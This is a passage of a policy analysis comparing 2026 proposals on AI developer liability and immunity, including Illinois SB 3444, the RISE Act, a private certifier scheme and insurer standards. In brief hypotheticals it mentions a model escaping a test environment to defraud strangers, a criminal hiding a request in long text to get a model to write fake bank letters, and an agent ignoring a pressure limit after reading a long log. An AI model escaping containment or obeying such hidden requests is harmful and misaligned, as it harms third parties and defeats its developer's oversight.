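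None of these proposals refers to a specific edition of an outside standard. A developer would qualify mainly by publishing documents about its own safety work or by satisfying a private certifier, so the question is whether anything would require the developer or the certifier to keep up with changes in safety practice.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. The bill would bar liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing, without meaningful human intervention, something that would be a crime if a person did it.

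Under SB 3444, ordinary law would still apply to smaller accidents. If a model acting alone seriously injured 99 people, they could sue the developer for negligence, but if it seriously injured 100, they could not. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the bill would not make companies pay into a fund for victims.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its test results at release. The protocol must summarize seven subjects, including the developer's tests, its safeguards and the thresholds at which it considers a risk critical. But the developer chooses the tests and thresholds, so it could set a very high threshold, describe it accurately and still qualify.

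No agency would review these documents. A court would probably examine them for the first time after a catastrophe, when victims sued.

The main conditions cover only what the developer did up to the day of release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after deployment, but the immunity does not depend on whether the developer carries out that monitoring. A developer can also skip the protocol and report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. That older evaluation may predate the best current tests.

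#### Three ways to count as compliant

A developer that has written a similar protocol can count as compliant by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the EU code of practice. This link could have kept the shield fairly current, because the code expects developers to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but the bill requires only that the developer "agrees to be bound". A developer that signed the code and later broke it might therefore keep its immunity in Illinois, although the European Commission could act against it.

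The developer can instead sign an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must require the developer to give the agency access to its models, help evaluate them, and let the government release information about evaluations of models that are already public. The developer does not have to pass these evaluations, but if it released a model after an alarming result, victims could use that result as evidence of recklessness.

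A separate clause allows developers to qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A developer could therefore qualify for immunity in Illinois by following California's law, even though that law does not offer immunity.

#### A sunset without a date

SB 3444 would "no longer apply" if the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. This sunset clause depends on an event instead of a date, so it avoids the repeated deadlines that caused problems for the federal threat-sharing law. It makes sense if legislators see a state law as a stopgap until Congress acts.

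The immunity ends when Congress acts, which has little to do with whether the shield is out of date. It could end while the developer's practices are still sound if Congress acts quickly, or last indefinitely if Congress never acts, however much researchers learn about AI safety.

The clause also leaves unclear whether a federal rule that overlapped with only part of the bill, such as one that only required incident reports, would end all of it. The bill names no official to decide this, so developers might not find out until a court ruled. An executive order that invites companies to submit models for review, like the one President Trump signed in June 2026, would probably not trigger the clause, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that imposes requirements.

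The Act also has no savings clause. If a catastrophe happened in June, federal rules took effect in July and victims sued in August, the developer would argue that the immunity still covered the catastrophe, and the victims would reply that the Act no longer applied at all. Developers could end up with new federal duties and no immunity, unless Congress provided its own.

### What Illinois enacted instead

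OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Munis that courts do not typically consider a company's state of mind in cases about highly dangerous activities. Under strict liability, which applies to activities such as blasting, a company is liable even if it was careful. SB 3444 would have given developers far more protection than that, because even proof of carelessness would not have been enough to hold them liable.

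The bill never left committee. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate set four successive deadlines for it and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

The legislature passed SB 315 instead, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, according to The Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. The law imposes duties on frontier developers without offering them immunity. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for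 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but they can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

Under SB 315, a developer can comply by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and requires audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. A weak federal rule would therefore not displace the state's requirements, whereas it might have ended SB 3444.

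### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. The bill proposes immunity for AI developers when their product makes an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. An error can be a false or incomplete answer that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to perform a claimed function. The immunity would override state law but would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation, recklessness or willful misconduct.

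The bill does not protect the professional. If a medical tool missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor for relying on it but not the developer for building it badly. That division is reasonable if the doctor knows the tool's weaknesses, so most of the conditions are about disclosure.

Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification, and must maintain both afterward. The model card describes the product's training data, tests, performance, limits and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape its behavior, including those hidden from users. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

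No agency checks any of this in advance, so a court would have to decide after someone sued.

#### A test that compares competitors

The model card must be "consistent with industry standards" and at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". The bill does not specify which peers count, or whether a developer must match the average card or the best one.

Suppose five companies sell software that summarizes medical records. Their model cards report tests for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 kinds of error. A sixth company is deciding how many kinds its card must cover.

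| Whom the sixth company must match | Today | If the strongest company cuts its tests from 20 to 8 | If all five test for only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest peer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The middle peer | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The average | 8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| The strongest peer | 20 | 8 | 2 |

The choice of reading matters a great deal today, but if every company is lax, every reading produces the same low standard, and the peer comparison could protect the whole industry. This would reverse the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tugboat owner lost even though other owners also went without radios.

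The bill has some protection against this. If a standards body has published a demanding standard for model cards, the phrase "consistent with industry standards" could set a higher minimum than the peers do. The card also has to cover every subject in the definition, so an industry could not agree to leave out limitations. But the comparison concerns how well the card describes the product. A developer can describe a poor test rigorously, and a product can be much worse than its competitors while its card is just as thorough.

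The test can also become stricter without any action by legislators. If the strongest company starts testing for 30 kinds of error, the average rises to 10. Because developers must "continuously" maintain their cards, a plaintiff could argue that a card good enough last year is now too weak. The bill has no grace period for catching up with peers, but a court would probably not require a developer to match a competitor's improvement immediately.

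#### Thirty days to disclose a failure

The bill also explicitly requires a developer to revise its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity for later harm that the missing update causes.

This is much faster than Ohio's year or the five to eight years of a SAFETY Act designation, but the 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, not when researchers publish it. A developer that doesn't read outside research could therefore keep its immunity longer than one that does, as under Utah's rule on known cyber threats, unless a court considered its ignorance reckless.

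The duty is also limited to disclosing the failure, so the developer does not have to fix it. A developer could add a warning to its model card on day 29, leave the product unchanged and remain immune, unless a court found that reckless. If it gave no warning, the victim would still have to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. If a doctor admitted that she never read the model card, for example, the developer would keep its immunity despite missing the deadline.

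The RISE Act has no sunset clause and does not require Congress or an agency to review the immunity.

### Private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes having experts check a developer's practices before anyone sues. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to take part would receive a safe harbor from tort claims over harm caused by people who misuse their models.

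Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud. He argues that intelligence has so many possible uses that nearly any misuse could seem foreseeable to a jury, and that one bad ruling could set the US industry back by months. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse a criminal's request, while a phone company cannot easily do anything similar. His plan partly accounts for this difference by making safeguards a condition of protection.

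The safe harbor would not cover a company's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded strangers, the victims could still sue the company. Developers would also remain liable under civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes.

Ball also offers a weaker version, in which the full safe harbor would apply only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, and become a rebuttable presumption above it. SB 3444 would do almost the reverse by starting its immunity at $1 billion.

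#### Renewal and revocation

The plan has several ways to keep protection current:

- The certifier can revise its standards at any time, without a vote by legislators.
- It audits each developer once a year and can revoke protection for noncompliance.
- The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to license it again.
- The commission can revoke a certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.
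- A developer loses the safe harbor if its behavior was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

A certifier could adopt a better test within weeks. But if all the certifiers used the same outdated test, the commission could only threaten their licenses. It could not write a better test itself, because it would have no broad power to make rules. Ball also does not specify how often licenses would be reviewed or whether revoking one would affect claims over earlier harm.

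He also objects that legislators often define a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing power, which becomes cheaper over time, so the definition gradually covers smaller companies and weaker models. When the definition determines who has a safety duty, this adds paperwork for small firms, but in SB 3444, which uses 10^26 computing operations or a computing cost of $100 million, it would extend immunity to more developers each year without a vote.

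#### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Several certifiers would compete for clients, which could lower costs and encourage new methods but could also lead developers to choose the least demanding certifier. In Texas, a company can already choose the easiest recognized framework, but the framework's publisher does not depend on that company for income, whereas a certifier might.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a certifier's license, all of the certifier's clients would lose protection, including developers that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

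The commission might hesitate to revoke the license of a certifier that covered most of the industry, because doing so would expose dozens of companies to lawsuits on the same day. Developers might expect this and choose a lenient certifier anyway. A smaller penalty, such as giving clients three months to find another certifier, would deter less but be easier to impose. Ball also suggests limiting certifiers' financial ties to AI companies and the share of their staff who come from the industry.

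In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose other safeguards: standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A serious incident or new release would lead to another review. If a safe harbor depended on such findings, it would expire because of a change relevant to safety, whereas SB 3444 would end because of federal legislation. But developers would have less warning before losing protection, and someone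 would have to monitor each assumption.

### Standards that insurers maintain

Insurers could also keep safety standards current, because they lose money when their customers follow bad ones. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They want a similar body to maintain detailed standards for AI agents and update them as incidents reveal new problems. Insurers could consider audits against these standards when deciding whom to cover, and use test results to set prices.

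AI advances so quickly that the standards need frequent revision. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about eightfold between annual audits. Insurers usually learn from years of past claims, but those claims would involve much weaker systems, so Trout and colleagues recommend testing current products instead.

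Insurers are not always vigilant, however. In one survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The report's lead author works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, which may make him more optimistic about what the industry can do.

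An insurer cares about a developer's practices because it may have to pay the developer's victims. If immunity bars the victims' claims, the insurer has nothing to pay and much less reason to demand a better test. Insurers could therefore maintain standards more effectively under a cap on damages with compulsory insurance, as in the SAFETY Act, than under full immunity.

Insurers would also find it difficult to cover the catastrophes in SB 3444. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer billions of dollars in AI coverage by 2030 if they work together, but that the largest risks may need government support or a fund shared among developers.

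### One failure and three accidents

A hypothetical developer, Calder, releases a frontier model in January 2027 after meeting every condition of all three proposals. On March 1, researchers report a new failure in which the model stops following rules from the beginning of its instructions when it reads a very long document. Calder does not fix the problem, and three accidents follow on September 1.

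- **Chemical plant:** An agent running a plant on its own reads a long maintenance log, ignores a pressure limit and releases gas that seriously injures 120 people. A human operator who did this would be guilty of a crime.
- **Patient:** A doctor uses the model to summarize a long medical record. The summary leaves out an allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction to a drug.
- **Scam:** A criminal hides a request in a very long text, gets the model to write convincing fake bank letters, and steals $2 million.

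| | Chemical plant | Patient | Scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Immune unless Calder was reckless | Not covered | Not covered |
| RISE Act | Not covered | Immune if Calder disclosed the failure in time or had not discovered it, unless it was reckless | Not covered |
| Ball's plan | Not covered, because nobody misused the model | Not covered, for the same reason | Protected while certified, unless Calder was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |

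Calder's protection under SB 3444 would probably survive if nobody at the company had read the research. The failure appeared after the release, so it would not affect whether Calder had followed its protocol beforehand. If Calder's engineers had read the research and understood the danger, the injured people could argue that leaving the model unchanged for six months was reckless. They would need emails or meeting notes to prove that the engineers knew. For this model, the update lag has no limit unless federal rules end the Act.

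Under the RISE Act, the result depends on what Calder knew and disclosed. If Calder discovered the failure on March 1, it had until March 31 to update its documents. If it met that deadline, the patient would probably lose, even though Calder had never repaired the model. If it missed the deadline, the patient could win by showing that the doctor would have checked the full record after reading a warning. If Calder never learned of the failure, the 30-day period would not have started.

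Suppose that, under Ball's plan, the certifier last audited Calder in January 2027. The next audit would be in January 2028, four months after the scam, so Calder would probably still have its certificate when the scam happened. If the certifier added the new failure to its standard before that audit, the update lag would be ten months. A more attentive certifier could have contacted Calder in March and revoked its protection when Calder did nothing. The victims could also argue that ignoring a published failure for six months was grossly negligent, which is easier to prove than recklessness.

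The proposals treat the same neglect differently, and none automatically ends protection when researchers publish a failure. Under Ball's plan, the injured plant workers and the patient could sue under ordinary law, and the published research would be strong evidence that Calder was careless.

### The federal position in late 2026

Federal lawmakers have recently focused more on regulating AI developers and making them liable than on giving them immunity. The Trump administration has also argued for liability, mainly as an alternative to new rules.

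#### A three-year limit on state laws

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would have become federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce.

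The sunset clause in this draft favors the states because they would regain their power after three years unless Congress renewed the restriction. Opponents still thought three years was too long in such a fast-moving field. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the override a "generational mistake". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the proposal was still much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025.

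Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Like Ball's plan, it gives private bodies a role in checking developers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these bodies were independent of the AI industry (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). These reports could expose lenient verifiers, but Congress or a regulator would still have to act on them.

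Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December it was one of three major frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The effect on a state immunity law is less clear, because such a law would give the public less protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were also negotiating a separate bill that would create a duty of care for developers and override state AI laws, but had not published a text.

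#### Liability instead of new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making AI companies liable for their products would do the most to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. On October 9, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that fail to do so, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

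Liability can replace regulation only if injured people can win their cases, which is uncertain. Eastland reports that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

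Several proposals try to close this gap:

| Proposal | Status | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, from Trahan | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 | Liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care |
| Bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Announced by October 1, 2026 | Liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Outline in November 2026, then a discussion draft | Liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

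The CLAIM Act is almost the opposite of SB 3444. Because reasonable care would not be a defense, a developer could not escape liability by following an outdated standard. It would have a financial reason to look for new failures even if no standard, certifier or regulator required it to. However, it would also pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent, which could discourage some useful products.

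The Hawley–Murphy bill would let the parties argue more about current practice, because a court would have to decide which limits were reasonable. A developer could cite an industry standard as evidence, and the victim could respond with newer research, much as in an ordinary negligence case.

The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with direct oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The administration is moving faster on outside checks, and its task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.
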